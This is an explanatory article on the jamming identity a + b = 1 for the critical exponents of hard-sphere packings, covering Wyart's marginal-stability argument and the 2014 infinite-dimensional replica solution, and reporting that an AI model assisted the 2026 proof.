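# The 2026 proof of the jamming identity a + b = 1 by Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and Claude

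## What jamming is and which numbers describe it

The jamming identity, a + b = 1, relates two numbers in the theory of how a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid. Parisi and Zamponi (2026) proved it in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, using a central step from the AI model Claude. Twelve years earlier, Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues had found numerically that the sum was 1 but failed to derive it.

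Giorgio Parisi, born in Rome in 1948, received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on disorder and fluctuations in physical systems, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Giorgio Parisi*. He works at Sapienza University of Rome and at an institute of Beihang University in Hangzhou. Francesco Zamponi is a theoretical physicist at Sapienza who previously worked at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. They did the 2014 work with Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan and Pierfrancesco Urbani. Claude is a large language model from the US company Anthropic. Such a program is trained on an enormous amount of text and answers written requests with prose, computer code or mathematics. The conversation that led to the proof took 40 requests.

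### Spheres in a box

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles, such as sand or foam, becomes rigid without forming a crystal. In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi suggests picturing a box of tennis balls that float without weight or friction. When there are only a few balls, they fly about like the molecules of a gas. If more are added, or the balls are inflated, soon none can move far without hitting another. At a certain density, every ball's neighbours pin it in place and the whole collection becomes rigid.

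Balls that have time to line up in a regular pattern, like oranges on a market stall, form a crystal, but balls squeezed together quickly lock before any pattern can form. Bruinsma, in *The simplest model of jamming*, writes that the densest crystal fills about 74% of the available space, while balls compacted from a random start never fill more than about 64%. Arrangements with densities in between can be built deliberately, but random compaction does not produce them.

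A jammed packing is harder to describe than a crystal because it has no small block that repeats throughout. The pattern also differs each time a packing is made. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They found hidden patterns in the climate and in other complex phenomena* (2021) gives the example of identical discs that form a new irregular pattern every time, even when the squeezing is repeated exactly. A theory of jamming therefore has little to gain from predicting where each ball ends up, but it can predict statistics, such as how many neighbours a ball touches and how hard they press on it.

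The number of contacts follows from counting equations and unknowns. In a rigid packing of 1,000 frictionless spheres in three dimensions, the forces on each sphere must cancel in all three directions, which gives 3,000 equations. Each contact adds one unknown, the size of its force, because without friction two spheres can only push each other along the line between their centres. With clearly fewer than 3,000 contacts there are too few unknowns, and in general no set of forces will balance, so the packing cannot carry pressure.

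The number of contacts also has an upper limit. Each contact requires the distance between two centres to be exactly one diameter, which is one condition on the coordinates, and 3,000 coordinates cannot in general satisfy many more than 3,000 conditions. A crystal can exceed this limit because its arrangement is regular (in the densest one, each sphere touches twelve others). A disordered packing lacks that regularity and jams with about 3,000 contacts. Since every contact belongs to two spheres, this gives an average of six per sphere. The same calculation gives four in a plane and 2d in d dimensions.

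Physicists call such a packing isostatic, meaning that it has exactly as many contacts as it needs to be rigid. The count leaves out "rattlers", spheres that sit loose among their neighbours and carry no force, and it needs a small correction that depends on the walls of the box. Isostaticity is also an idealisation, and Bruinsma points out that the idea becomes awkward for real particles because they are not perfectly smooth.

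In an isostatic packing, the geometry alone determines all the contact forces, up to one overall factor that corresponds to the pressure. If a single contact opens, the packing is no longer quite rigid, and the spheres can shift together in a "soft mode" while every other contact stays closed. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2015) relied on both properties in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, where they studied simulated packings that started from as many as 16,384 spheres.

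### Three power laws

Averages like "six contacts per sphere" give little information about the weakest forces and the narrowest gaps, which are where a packing is vulnerable. These are more usefully described by a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting values. If y grows as x^(1/2), a hundredfold increase in x gives a tenfold increase in y, whether x goes from 1 to 100 or from a millionth to a ten-thousandth. If the power is −1/2, the same increase in x reduces y to a tenth of its value. Near a transition such as jamming, physicists call the power a critical exponent. Jamming has three measurable critical exponents, which Parisi and Zamponi write as α, θ and κ.

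The exponent α describes near misses, the many pairs of spheres in a jammed packing that almost touch. The density of these gaps (the number of pairs per unit of gap width) grows as gap^(−α) as the gap shrinks towards zero. Many older papers write γ for this exponent. Its value in the 2014 theory is about 0.41, so the density is nearly seven times higher at a gap a hundred times narrower. The total number of near misses up to a given maximum gap falls to about a fifteenth when that maximum is made a hundred times smaller, whereas it would fall to a hundredth if the gaps were spread evenly.

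Weak contact forces are scarce, unlike small gaps. The density of contacts with force w falls as w^θ when w goes to zero, with θ about 0.42, so the density is about seven times lower at a force a hundred times weaker.

The third exponent, κ, describes how much spheres can still move just before they jam. Hard spheres with some thermal energy jiggle in tight cages, and as they approach jamming, their pressure relative to the density and temperature grows without limit. The average squared distance a sphere strays over long times falls as pressure^(−κ), with κ about 1.42. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014) gives κ = 2 for a single sphere rattling between fixed neighbours. If the pressure rises a hundredfold, the squared distance falls by a factor of 10,000 for that single sphere, but by a factor of only about 680 in a real packing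 near jamming, because the spheres move together.

The density at which a packing jams depends on how one prepares it, but in simulations the exponents do not appear to. They also hardly seem to depend on the number of dimensions. *Glass and Jamming Transitions* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2016) puts the measured gap exponent at about 0.40 in everything from two dimensions to twelve. This consistency suggests that the exponents do not come from the details of the spheres.

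### Spheres and neural networks as the same problem

In a constraint satisfaction problem, one looks for values of a list of variables that meet every condition on another list. *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Franz, Parisi and colleagues, 2017) describes sphere packing this way. The variables are the coordinates of the spheres, and the conditions are that no two spheres overlap. Each pair has one condition, so 1,000 spheres have 499,500 conditions. A gap measures how far a pair is from violating its condition, and a contact is a condition that is only just met.

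At low density there are many solutions. As the density rises, the set of solutions shrinks, and at jamming its volume reaches zero. Beyond that point the spheres would have to overlap, which only soft spheres can do. Researchers call this boundary the SAT/UNSAT threshold, for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". Identical spheres can usually be packed more densely without overlapping if they form a crystal, so the comparison with jamming holds only for disordered arrangements.

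A second case is a neural network that must classify data. The simplest kind, the perceptron, multiplies each number in an input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and assigns the input to one of two classes depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are the variables, and each training example adds the condition that its total fall on the correct side of the threshold. Many settings of the weights work when there are few examples, but when there are too many random examples, no setting classifies them all correctly. Zamponi calls this a jamming transition too.

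The perceptron shares more than vocabulary with jamming, but only in some cases. When it has to meet its conditions strictly, the solutions form one connected region, and Franz and colleagues found none of the unusual power laws at the threshold. They then relaxed the conditions so that an example may land slightly on the wrong side. Under these relaxed conditions, the solutions can break up into many disconnected clusters, and where they do, the threshold has the same exponents as a packing of spheres. A perceptron has no spheres or physical forces, but it shares this clustering with packings, and Franz and colleagues conjectured that a large class of such problems has the same exponents.

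### Why theorists use infinitely many dimensions

Deriving the exponents from the positions of real spheres is very hard. Physicists usually start from a case they can solve and treat the real one as a small departure from it. For a thin gas they start from particles that don't interact, and for a crystal from a perfect lattice, but a jammed packing isn't close to either.

A third starting point is to change the dimension of space. A sphere in d dimensions is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre, where each point has d coordinates, and d can be 10 or 1,000. If we can solve the problem for infinite d, then 1/d serves as the small quantity, and we can hope that the answer for d = 3 is not too different.

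Zamponi (2015), in the slides *Exact computation of the critical exponents of the jamming transition*, gives a geometric reason why the infinite-dimensional case is solvable. The number of spheres that could touch a given sphere at once grows exponentially with the dimension d, but at jamming only about 2d do, so two spheres that touch a third are almost never near each other. The influences on any one sphere are then independent, and the theory can replace them with a suitable average, which physicists call a mean field. A footnote in the slides describes the solution as "Exact for theoretical physics, not rigorous for the moment".

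The exact theory of jamming in infinite dimension is useful even to people who only care about three dimensions, because the measured exponents change so little with the dimension d. Nobody knew in advance that infinite-dimensional results would be useful for sand, and their relevance to many properties of glasses is still disputed.

### Clusters within clusters, and two ways of being barely stable

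The solution uses a method that Parisi developed in 1979 for spin glasses, metal alloys in which scattered magnetic atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. The method uses replicas, which are copies of the same system. For a glass, it compares the positions of the spheres in every pair of copies, with each copy moving independently. In an ordinary glass, all pairs differ by about the same amount. The copies are then interchangeable, a property called "replica symmetry".

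When the glass is compressed further, this stops being true. Some pairs of copies are now much closer than others, because the arrangements open to the glass have split into clusters. With more compression, each cluster splits into smaller clusters, which split in turn. Full replica symmetry breaking, or fullRSB, is Parisi's description of a system in which this splitting continues without end. The 2014 paper on fractal landscapes compares it to a lake district. When the water is high, each glass is a lake between mountains, and a boat can go anywhere on its own lake. As the level drops, the lake turns into a wetland of ponds, with smaller ponds inside the larger ones. The first split is called the Gardner transition, after the physicist Elizabeth Gardner, who described it for spin glasses in 1985. In the infinite-dimensional theory, a glass always passes through this transition before it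 jams, and at jamming each of the smallest clusters has shrunk to a single arrangement.

A fullRSB state is only just stable. In an ordinary glass, any small change to the pattern of clusters meets resistance, like a ball pushed up the side of a bowl. In a fullRSB state, the bowl is flat in one direction, so a small change in that direction meets no resistance. The replicon, which measures this resistance, is zero. This is called marginal stability in phase space, the space of all possible arrangements.

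Mechanical marginal stability concerns the network of contacts in one particular packing. If a push opens a contact that carries only a weak force, the packing starts to move along the soft mode that this contact was blocking. It moves until a small gap closes and the new contact stops it. With too many weak contacts or too few small gaps, the packing would be unstable. A mechanically marginal packing has just enough small gaps to remain stable given its weak contacts.

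These two conditions have no obvious connection, but both constrain the exponents α, θ and κ. One comes from a calculation about copies of a system in infinitely many dimensions, and the other from considering what happens when someone pushes on a pile of balls. The 2014 theory obtains α, θ and κ from three internal exponents, a, b and c, while the mechanical argument relates α, θ and κ directly, without using clusters. The two accounts agree only if a + b = 1, in which case measuring any one of α, θ and κ fixes the other two.

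## The mechanical argument linking weak forces and small gaps, 2012 to 2014

Matthieu Wyart, a physicist then at New York University, derived the mechanical condition in 2012, before the theory in infinite dimensions had produced values for α, θ and κ. In *Stability at Random Close Packing*, he worked out when a jammed packing can become denser by exchanging one contact for another, and arrived at the inequality α ≥ 1/(2 + θ). A packing with more weak contacts (a smaller θ) must have more near misses (a larger α).

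### Opening one contact

A packing with n contacts sits in a box whose walls press inward at a fixed pressure. Hard spheres store no energy, so the only relevant energy is the pressure times the volume of the box. The packing is unstable if some rearrangement reduces the volume.

Wyart takes one contact, which carries a force w, and pushes its two spheres apart by a small distance s while all the other contacts stay closed. In an isostatic packing only one motion does this, the soft mode of that contact. Pushing the spheres apart takes work w·s, the force times the distance. The spheres at every other contact stay the same distance apart, so the forces there do no work, and all of w·s goes into pushing the walls outward. To a first approximation, opening a contact therefore always makes the packing larger.

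The correction comes from Pythagoras' theorem. During the motion, touching spheres also slide past each other. If one of them moves sideways by s in a straight line, the distance between the two centres grows by about s²/2, with the diameter as the unit of length. To stay in contact the spheres must move closer by that amount, which leaves room for the walls to move in. One contact contributes very little, but the soft mode moves spheres throughout the packing, so all n contacts contribute. With the average contact force as the unit of force, the total is

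pressure × change in volume ≈ w·s − A·n·s²,

where A is a constant of order one. While s is tiny the first term is larger, and the pressure pushes the contact shut again. The two terms cancel at s* = w/(A·n). Beyond that point the box is smaller than it was at the start, and the packing collapses into a denser one.

A near miss can prevent the collapse if the motion closes the small gap before s*, because the new contact blocks the motion. Kallus and Torquato (2014) point out in *Marginal stability in jammed packings* that near misses carry no force, so they are irrelevant to static stability and matter only for dynamic stability.

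### From distances to exponents

The weakest contact is the most dangerous, because s* is proportional to w. The density of contacts with force w falls as w^θ, so about n·w^(1+θ) contacts are weaker than w. Setting this number to one gives the typical weakest force, w_min ~ n^(−1/(1+θ)), where the sign ~ leaves out constant factors. This contact endangers the packing once it has opened by

s* ~ w_min/n ~ n^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)).

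The smallest gap, h_min, follows in the same way. About n·h^(1−α) gaps are narrower than h, and setting this number to one gives h_min ~ n^(−1/(1−α)). Neighbouring spheres in the soft mode move relative to each other by about s, so the first new contact forms when s reaches about h_min.

For stability, h_min must not exceed s*. In a very large packing this depends only on the exponents: 1/(1−α) must be at least (2+θ)/(1+θ). Taking reciprocals gives 1 − α ≤ (1+θ)/(2+θ), and therefore

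α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

With 10,000 contacts and θ = 0.42, and ignoring constant factors, the weakest force is about 0.0015 times the average. That contact can open by only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ diameters before the packing fails. If the gaps were spread evenly, the smallest would be about 10⁻⁴ diameters, more than 600 times too wide. With α at about 0.41, the smallest gap is about as narrow as required.

The derivation requires the soft mode to move spheres throughout the packing by about the same distance. In an ordinary solid, the effect of pushing two particles apart fades with distance. An isostatic packing is different because its rigidity depends on the number of contacts in the whole packing. Wyart showed that, for a typical contact, the motion is as widespread as the contact forces. He assumed the same for the weakest contacts, and also assumed that the forces are independent enough for the estimate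 of w_min to work.

### Why packings should sit at the edge

The inequality would still hold if α were much larger than 1/(2 + θ). To turn it into an equation, one must also explain why packings have no more near misses than the inequality requires.

Wyart considers a packing that violates the inequality. When its weakest contact opens, the packing moves well past s* before a new contact stops it, and the new contact then carries a force far larger than w_min. This changes the other forces throughout the packing by random amounts of a similar size. Many of the weak forces would have to become negative, but spheres can only push, so those contacts open too and set off further changes. This avalanche ends only when the inequality holds. Wyart suggests that something like this happens whenever a packing forms, and that the motion dies out soon after large avalanches become impossible, which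 leaves the packing close to the limit set by the inequality.

The avalanche explains why packings do not stay on the unstable side of the boundary. The argument has to assume, as a matter of how packings form, that they stop just after crossing it, because mechanics would also allow a packing with many more near misses than stability requires.

In *Marginal Stability in Structural, Spin and Electron Glasses*, Müller and Wyart (2014) tried to show that α equals the bound, 1/(2 + θ). They considered a packing under a slowly growing load, with more force on one pair of walls than on the others. If α were strictly above the bound, contacts would open one at a time, without avalanches. They estimated that these openings would account for only about 1/n of the deformation that the load produces. The openings must therefore come in avalanches, which are possible only if α equals the bound. They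 call this a proof, but it uses two scaling estimates whose derivation they left to a later paper. It also concerns slowly deformed packings, and a freshly compressed packing need not have the same history.

Similar inequalities exist for other disordered systems, and they do not always become equalities. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every magnetic atom interacts with every other, the number of atoms in weak local fields must vanish at least in proportion to the field. Calculations for the lowest-energy state confirm that it vanishes exactly in proportion. For foams and metallic glasses under shear, however, Müller and Wyart cite models in which the corresponding exponent is about 0.35 in three dimensions and 0.55 in two, above the 0 that stability requires. *Cohesion-induced hysteresis and breakdown of marginal stability in jammed granular materials* (2026)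 reports that packings of sticky particles violate a related condition, which ties the pressure to the number of contacts. Equality for hard, frictionless spheres is therefore a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one that simulations support.

### Extended and localised motions

Lerner, Düring and Wyart (2013), in *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings*, found that a contact can be weak for two reasons, so Wyart's assumption about the weakest contacts was only partly right. Some weak contacts have an extended soft mode, in which spheres everywhere move about as far as the pair being separated. The force is small because this motion happens to change the volume of the box very little. Other weak contacts have a localised soft mode, in which only a few nearby spheres move appreciably. Their force is small because the contact is almost cut off from the pressure on the walls.

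Localised motions come from buckling. A buckling sphere is wedged between three neighbours, with all four centres almost in one plane. The three neighbours exert large forces that nearly cancel, and a fourth supplies the small force needed to balance them. Without the fourth neighbour, the sphere can pop through the plane while the rest of the packing hardly moves. Charbonneau and colleagues call such spheres "bucklers".

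Lerner and colleagues measured different force exponents for the two groups, about 0.44 for extended contacts (θ_e) and about 0.17 for localised ones (θ_ℓ). Localised contacts outnumber extended ones at very low forces because their exponent is smaller, so counting all the weak forces in the packings gives a θ of about 0.17. Wyart's inequality keeps its form, but its force exponent must be θ_e.

A separate inequality holds for localised contacts. Since only a few pairs of spheres slide past each other, the term n·s² shrinks to about s², and the weakest contact can open by about w_min instead of w_min/n. Distant spheres move by only about w_min·s, so they close the smallest gap only when s reaches h_min/w_min. For stability this distance must be smaller than w_min, so h_min must be smaller than w_min². Substituting the powers of n for h_min and w_min gives α ≥ (1 − θ_ℓ)/2.

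Charbonneau and colleagues found that the share of spheres that are bucklers falls exponentially as the dimension d grows. A buckler has d + 1 contacts, the minimum that can hold a sphere in place, while the average sphere has 2d. In infinite dimensions only extended contacts remain, and the θ of about 0.42 in the 2014 theory is their exponent. Comparing a two- or three-dimensional packing with that theory therefore requires first separating out the localised contacts.

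### The relation for κ

In *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014) derived a second relation for packings just below the jamming density, where the spheres still rattle. The relation is κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ), where θ is again the exponent for the extended contacts.

Two hard spheres that collide repeatedly push each other apart on average, as if a spring sat between them. If h is now the average gap between them, the force is proportional to 1/h and the stiffness of the spring to 1/h². Stiffness is therefore proportional to the square of the force, so a contact with a tenth of the typical force has a hundredth of the typical stiffness. Near jamming, the typical gap is inversely proportional to the pressure. The squared displacement of a sphere rattling alone is proportional to h², so it falls as the inverse square of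 the pressure, which gives κ = 2.

To estimate how little resistance the collective motions of a real packing meet, DeGiuli and colleagues imagine cutting contacts. Just below jamming, the network of colliding pairs has slightly more contacts than rigidity requires. Cutting a small fraction q of them, slightly more than the surplus, creates motions that meet no resistance at all. The best contacts to cut are the weakest extended ones. Their forces are about q^(1/(1+θ)) times the typical force, so their stiffness is about q^(2/(1+θ)) times the typical stiffness. In the real network, where these contacts are still in place, the same motions meet a little resistance. Each motion spreads over the whole packing but stretches only the fraction q of springs, which contributes another factor of q. Its stiffness relative to a typical spring is then

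q · q^(2/(1+θ)) = q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)).

Compression counteracts this stiffness. When two spheres that press on each other slide sideways, the pressure between them pushes them further, just as pressing down on a ruler that has begun to bend makes it bend more. This effect is proportional to the force, 1/h, and the typical stiffness is 1/h², so the ratio of the two scales as h. The packing is stable if q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)) is at least about h. If it is only just stable, the two are equal and q ~ h^((1+θ)/(3+θ)).

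The last step is to find how far the spheres move. Thermal energy moves a soft spring further than a stiff one, in inverse proportion to the stiffness. Each collective motion is softer than the cut springs by a factor of q, but there are only about q such motions per sphere, so these two factors cancel. The squared displacement is therefore inversely proportional to the stiffness of the cut springs:

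h² · q^(−2/(1+θ)) ~ h² · h^(−2/(3+θ)) = h^(2 − 2/(3+θ)).

Since h is inversely proportional to the pressure, the final power is κ, which is about 1.416 for θ = 0.423. Brito and Wyart had earlier calculated 1.5 because they ignored how soft the weak contacts are. Localised contacts do not change the answer because, as DeGiuli and colleagues showed, cutting them produces stiffer motions than cutting the same number of extended ones.

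The relation for κ also assumes equality, but it concerns stability under small vibrations that leave the network unchanged, whereas the inequality for α concerns stability when contacts open and close. DeGiuli and colleagues took this equality from earlier simulations. The cutting argument also gives only a minimum for the number of soft motions, but they found the same exponents with a separate approximation that replaces the disordered network with a regular one with averaged springs. In *On Variational Arguments for Vibrational Modes near Jamming*, Yan, DeGiuli and Wyart (2016) later reported that simulations contradict one hypothesis of the variational argument for soft modes, and they gave a new version that avoids the problem and predicts the correct scaling.

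Together, the two relations give κ = 2/(1 + α), which is easier to test because it does not require sorting weak contacts into extended and localised ones. Neither relation determines the value of any exponent. In an experiment with plastic discs under shear, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials*, saw the force and gap exponents change substantially while still satisfying the mechanical relation. In 2013, Lerner and colleagues had listed as an open question what fixes the value of α if packings are marginally stable.

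## The 2014 solution and the unproved sum a + b = 1

The mechanical relations leave one exponent to be measured. Charbonneau, Kurchan and three colleagues (2013) obtained its value, along with those of the other two exponents, from a calculation in which no contact opens or closes. In *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III*, they solved the equations for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions. The paper went online in October 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2014. Two earlier papers in the series had worked out the entropy of the spheres and shown that the simplest solution, with a single level of clusters, becomes unstable near jamming. The third paper constructed the solution that replaces it.

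### Sorting the copies into clusters

The replica method is based on comparing m copies of a glass. For each pair of copies, we calculate the average squared distance between a sphere in one copy and the same sphere in the other. These distances form a table with m rows and m columns. In infinitely many dimensions, the entropy at a given density depends only on this table. The problem therefore reduces to finding the table at which the entropy is stationary, meaning that a tiny change to any entry leaves the entropy the same.

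If all pairs of copies are equally far apart, the table contains a single number and the calculation is short, but it gives κ = 1, α = 1 and θ = 0. Zamponi labelled these values of α and θ "plain wrong" in his slides. A more detailed table divides the copies into groups, with a smaller distance within groups than between them, and then divides each group into subgroups. With any finite number of levels, κ is still 1 and weak contact forces are not scarce.

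With infinitely many levels, the table becomes a function Δ(y), the squared distance between copies that share a cluster at level y. The largest clusters have y = 1, and y increases as the clusters get smaller. The maximum y is proportional to the pressure, so y has no upper limit at jamming. At the maximum y, Δ is the squared size of the cage in which a sphere rattles. If Δ(y) falls as y^(−κ), the squared cage size falls as pressure^(−κ).

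In their shorter paper on fractal landscapes, Charbonneau and colleagues looked for this hierarchy in simulations. They took a glass at some starting pressure, compressed it several times independently until it was practically jammed, and compared which spheres touched. The contact networks became more alike gradually as the starting pressure rose, as one would expect if each split into smaller clusters fixes a few more contacts. If a glass had only one level of clusters, the contacts would be fixed as soon as the glass formed.

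### Two functions that change with scale

Finding Δ(y) requires two more functions, which depend on y and on a gap h, measured in units of the sphere diameter divided by the dimension d. One can think of h as the gap between two spheres placed at the centres of their cages. It can be slightly negative even though the real spheres never overlap, because they can avoid each other as they rattle.

One function is a penalty for overlap. For the smallest clusters, it is zero when h is positive and grows as h² when h is negative. Larger clusters contain many smaller ones, and averaging over them smooths the transition at h = 0. The calculation therefore starts with the smallest clusters and moves to larger ones. It uses an equation that Parisi had found for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, with a different starting point because the particles are hard spheres.

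The other function, P(y, h), is the density of pairs with gap h at level y. Its calculation runs the opposite way, from the largest clusters to the smallest, and uses the penalty. At the smallest clusters, P gives statistics that can be measured in a packing. These are the distribution of gaps for positive h and the distribution of contact forces for negative h, with the force proportional to the size of h.

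The penalty and P together determine Δ(y), but calculating them requires Δ(y). Charbonneau and colleagues therefore started with a guess for Δ(y), calculated the penalty and then P, used them to get a better Δ(y), and repeated these steps until Δ(y) stopped changing. They ran the calculation on a computer with up to 100 levels. The resulting Δ(y) was a smooth curve rather than a staircase with a few steps, and for large y it followed a power law.

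### Where a, b and c enter

The exponents come from the behaviour at large y, which describes the smallest clusters of a packing close to jamming. At large y, P has a different form in each of three regions.

| Region of h | Form of P(y, h) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, with size about y^(−c) | y^c · p₀(h·y^c) | Typical contacts |
| Either sign, with size about y^(−b) | y^a · p₁(h·y^b) | The weakest contacts and narrowest gaps |
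| Positive, much larger than y^(−b) | p₂(h) | Ordinary gaps |

The contacts form a peak that becomes taller and narrower as y grows. Its height is proportional to y^c and its width to y^(−c), so its area, which measures the number of contacts, stays the same. A much narrower strip around h = 0, with width y^(−b) and height y^a, lies between this peak and the gaps. At y = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the peak is about 46 high and 0.02 wide, while the strip is about 15 high and 0.0015 wide.

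Δ(y) falls as y^(−(1+c)), with the same c, so κ = 1 + c. The other two measurable exponents follow from requiring P to be continuous where the regions meet.

On the gap side, p₁(t) must fall as t^(−α), where t is h·y^b up to a constant factor. This gives y^a · (h·y^b)^(−α) = y^(a−bα) · h^(−α). The ordinary gaps do not depend on y, so a − bα = 0 and α = a/b. On the contact side, both p₀ and p₁ must follow a power law with exponent θ. The strip then gives y^(a+bθ) · |h|^θ and the peak gives y^(c+cθ) · |h|^θ. These agree only if a + bθ = c + cθ, which gives θ = (c − a)/(b − c).

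The functions p₀ and p₂ depend on the density and on everything that happens at larger scales, so only the full numerical solution can provide them. The behavior in the strip does not depend on these details, so the exponents are the same for every jamming density in the theory, and studying the strip is enough to find them.

### Why b equals (1 + c)/2

Comparing powers of y gives the value of b without solving the equations. The equations for the penalty and for P contain a diffusion term, like the one that describes ink spreading in water, and a drift term that stretches or shrinks distances. The strip is the region where diffusion smooths the join at h = 0.

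For large y, the rate of diffusion falls as y^(−2−c). As y doubles, ink would spread over a squared distance of about y · y^(−2−c) = y^(−1−c), so its width would be about y^(−(1+c)/2). The strip has width y^(−b), so b = (1 + c)/2. The drift imposes no condition on b, because as y doubles it multiplies every distance by a fixed factor, whatever the width of the strip.

If b were smaller than (1 + c)/2, the strip would be so wide that diffusion would hardly matter, and nothing would smooth the join. If b were larger, diffusion would overwhelm every other term. Charbonneau and colleagues noted in their derivation that only b = (1 + c)/2 leads to a non-trivial equation.

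### The equation for J

Inside the strip, a function J(t) describes how diffusion changes the penalty. It satisfies

(c/2)·J″ = (cH − b)·t·J′ + J − H + (c²/4)·(J′)²,

with J(−∞) = 1 and J(+∞) = 0. Here J′ and J″ are the first and second derivatives of J with respect to t, and H(t) is the step function, equal to 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t. The step comes from the hard spheres, which are penalised for overlapping but not for being apart.

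The J″ term comes from diffusion, and the t·J′ term combines the drift with the shrinking of the strip as y grows. The last term makes the equation nonlinear, so adding two solutions does not give another solution. The conditions at infinity match J to the known penalty on either side. Far on the gap side there is no correction, so J is 0. Far on the contact side the correction approaches a constant at each level, which the definition of J scales to 1.

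The equation's only unknown number is c, which also determines b. Charbonneau and colleagues solved the equation by "shooting", which means guessing the missing starting values, following the equation to the far side, and adjusting the guess until J reaches the required value.

### How the equation for p₁ fixes a

The density in the strip satisfies

(c/2)·p₁″ = (a − cH)·p₁ + (b − cH)·t·p₁′ − (c²/2)·(p₁′J′ + p₁J″).

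This equation is linear in p₁, since J is already known. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so the overall size of p₁ is arbitrary, although its behaviour far from t = 0 is not.

For large positive t, a solution can fall as t^(−a/b), the power law that the gaps require, or explode roughly as e^(bt²/c). For large negative t, it can follow the power (c − a)/(b − c) that the contacts require, or again explode. Imposing the correct power law on the left determines the solution up to its overall size, and for most values of a this solution explodes on the right. Only special values of a give the correct power law on both sides, just as a string fixed at both ends vibrates only at certain frequencies. Since p₁ is a density, it must also be positive everywhere, which rules out solutions that change sign.

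This is an eigenvalue problem that gives a value a(c) for each c. Charbonneau and colleagues found a(c) by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

They first practised on a simpler model that leaves out J and is equivalent to a crowd of random walkers. Walkers on the gap side drift to infinity, while those on the contact side wander with steps that shrink as y grows. The exponent a follows from how quickly the crowd thins out at the boundary. In this model a is 0.29110 for c = 0.4 and 0.38923 for c = 0.5. They noted that the condition that fixes a is too complicated to give a simple formula in terms of c. Restoring J makes a only slightly smaller.

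### How marginal stability fixes c

At this point c could still be any number between 0 and 1. The replicon, the resistance to small changes in the pattern of clusters, provides the condition that fixes c.

The loop for Δ(y) ends when Δ agrees with a certain average over P at every level. Charbonneau and colleagues differentiated this requirement with respect to y. The result has the form

(slope of Δ at level y) × (1 − A(y)) = 0,

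where A(y) is half the scaled density times the integral of P multiplied by the squared curvature of the penalty. With a finite number of levels, Δ(y) is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step, so the equation holds whatever the value of A. With infinitely many levels the slope is not zero, and A(y) must equal 1. A separate calculation showed that the replicon is proportional to 1 − A at the smallest clusters, so A = 1 means that the replicon vanishes.

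The same equation gives the number of contacts. At the smallest clusters, the suitably scaled curvature of the penalty is 1 for contacts and 0 for gaps, so near jamming A is the average number of contacts per sphere divided by 2d. Setting A to 1 gives an average of 2d contacts per sphere. The theory therefore predicts that jammed packings are isostatic at every jamming density, without counting forces and equations.

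To find c, one differentiates once more. Since A equals 1 at every level, its derivative is zero. Typical contacts and ordinary gaps do not contribute to this derivative, because the curvature there stays at 1 or 0. Only the strip remains, where the curvature is f(t) = H + (c/2)·J″ and falls from 1 on the contact side to 0 on the gap side. With the integrals

N = ∫ p₁·f²·(1 − f) dt and D = ∫ p₁·(f′)² dt,

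taken over all t, the condition is D = 2N. The D comes from diffusion, which smooths the curvature, and the 2N from the remaining terms in the flow. All powers of y cancel, and so does the density.

To solve the equations numerically, one picks a trial value of c, sets b = (1 + c)/2, solves for J, finds p₁ and a, and calculates D/N. If the ratio is not 2, one tries another c. In 2026, Parisi and Zamponi reused both equations and the condition D = 2N unchanged.

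### The numbers

The search gave a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787 and c = 0.41574, with an estimated error of less than one unit in the last digit. The measurable exponents follow by arithmetic:

- α = a/b = 0.29213/0.70787 = 0.41269
- θ = (c − a)/(b − c) = 0.12361/0.29213 = 0.42313
- κ = 1 + c = 1.41574

The published value of θ is 0.42311. The difference comes from rounding. Because θ changes almost six times as fast as c, an unprinted sixth digit of c can shift the fifth digit of θ by two units.

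The sum of a and b is 0.29213 + 0.70787 = 1.00000. Both mechanical relations hold too. With θ = 0.42311, the formula 1/(2 + θ) gives 1/2.42311 = 0.41269, which equals α. The formula 2 − 2/(3 + θ) gives 2 − 2/3.42311 = 1.41574, which equals κ.

Charbonneau and colleagues also tested κ in simulations of 8,000 spheres in three, four, six and eight dimensions, at pressures from 10² to 10⁸. Over this range, the squared cage size would shrink by a factor about three times larger with Brito and Wyart's κ = 1.5 than with κ = 1.41574. The smaller exponent fitted the simulation data better in every dimension tested.

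### From a + b = 1 to the mechanical relations

The agreement with mechanics depends entirely on the sum. Since b = (1 + c)/2, we can replace c by 2b − 1, which makes b − c equal to 1 − b. Adding 2 to the formula for θ then gives

2 + θ = (2b − c − a)/(b − c) = (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Multiplying by α = a/b gives

α·(2 + θ) = a(1 − a) / [b(1 − b)].

If a + b = 1, then 1 − a = b and 1 − b = a. The right-hand side becomes ab/(ba) = 1, so α = 1/(2 + θ), and Wyart's bound holds with equality.

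The argument also works in reverse. The right-hand side equals 1 only if a(1 − a) = b(1 − b), or equivalently (a − b)(1 − a − b) = 0. In the theory a is smaller than b, so the second factor must be zero, which gives a + b = 1.

The relation κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ) follows similarly. Adding 1 to 2 + θ gives 3 + θ = (2 − a − b)/(1 − b), which equals 1/(1 − b) if a + b = 1. Then 2 − 2/(3 + θ) = 2 − 2(1 − b) = 2b = 1 + c = κ.

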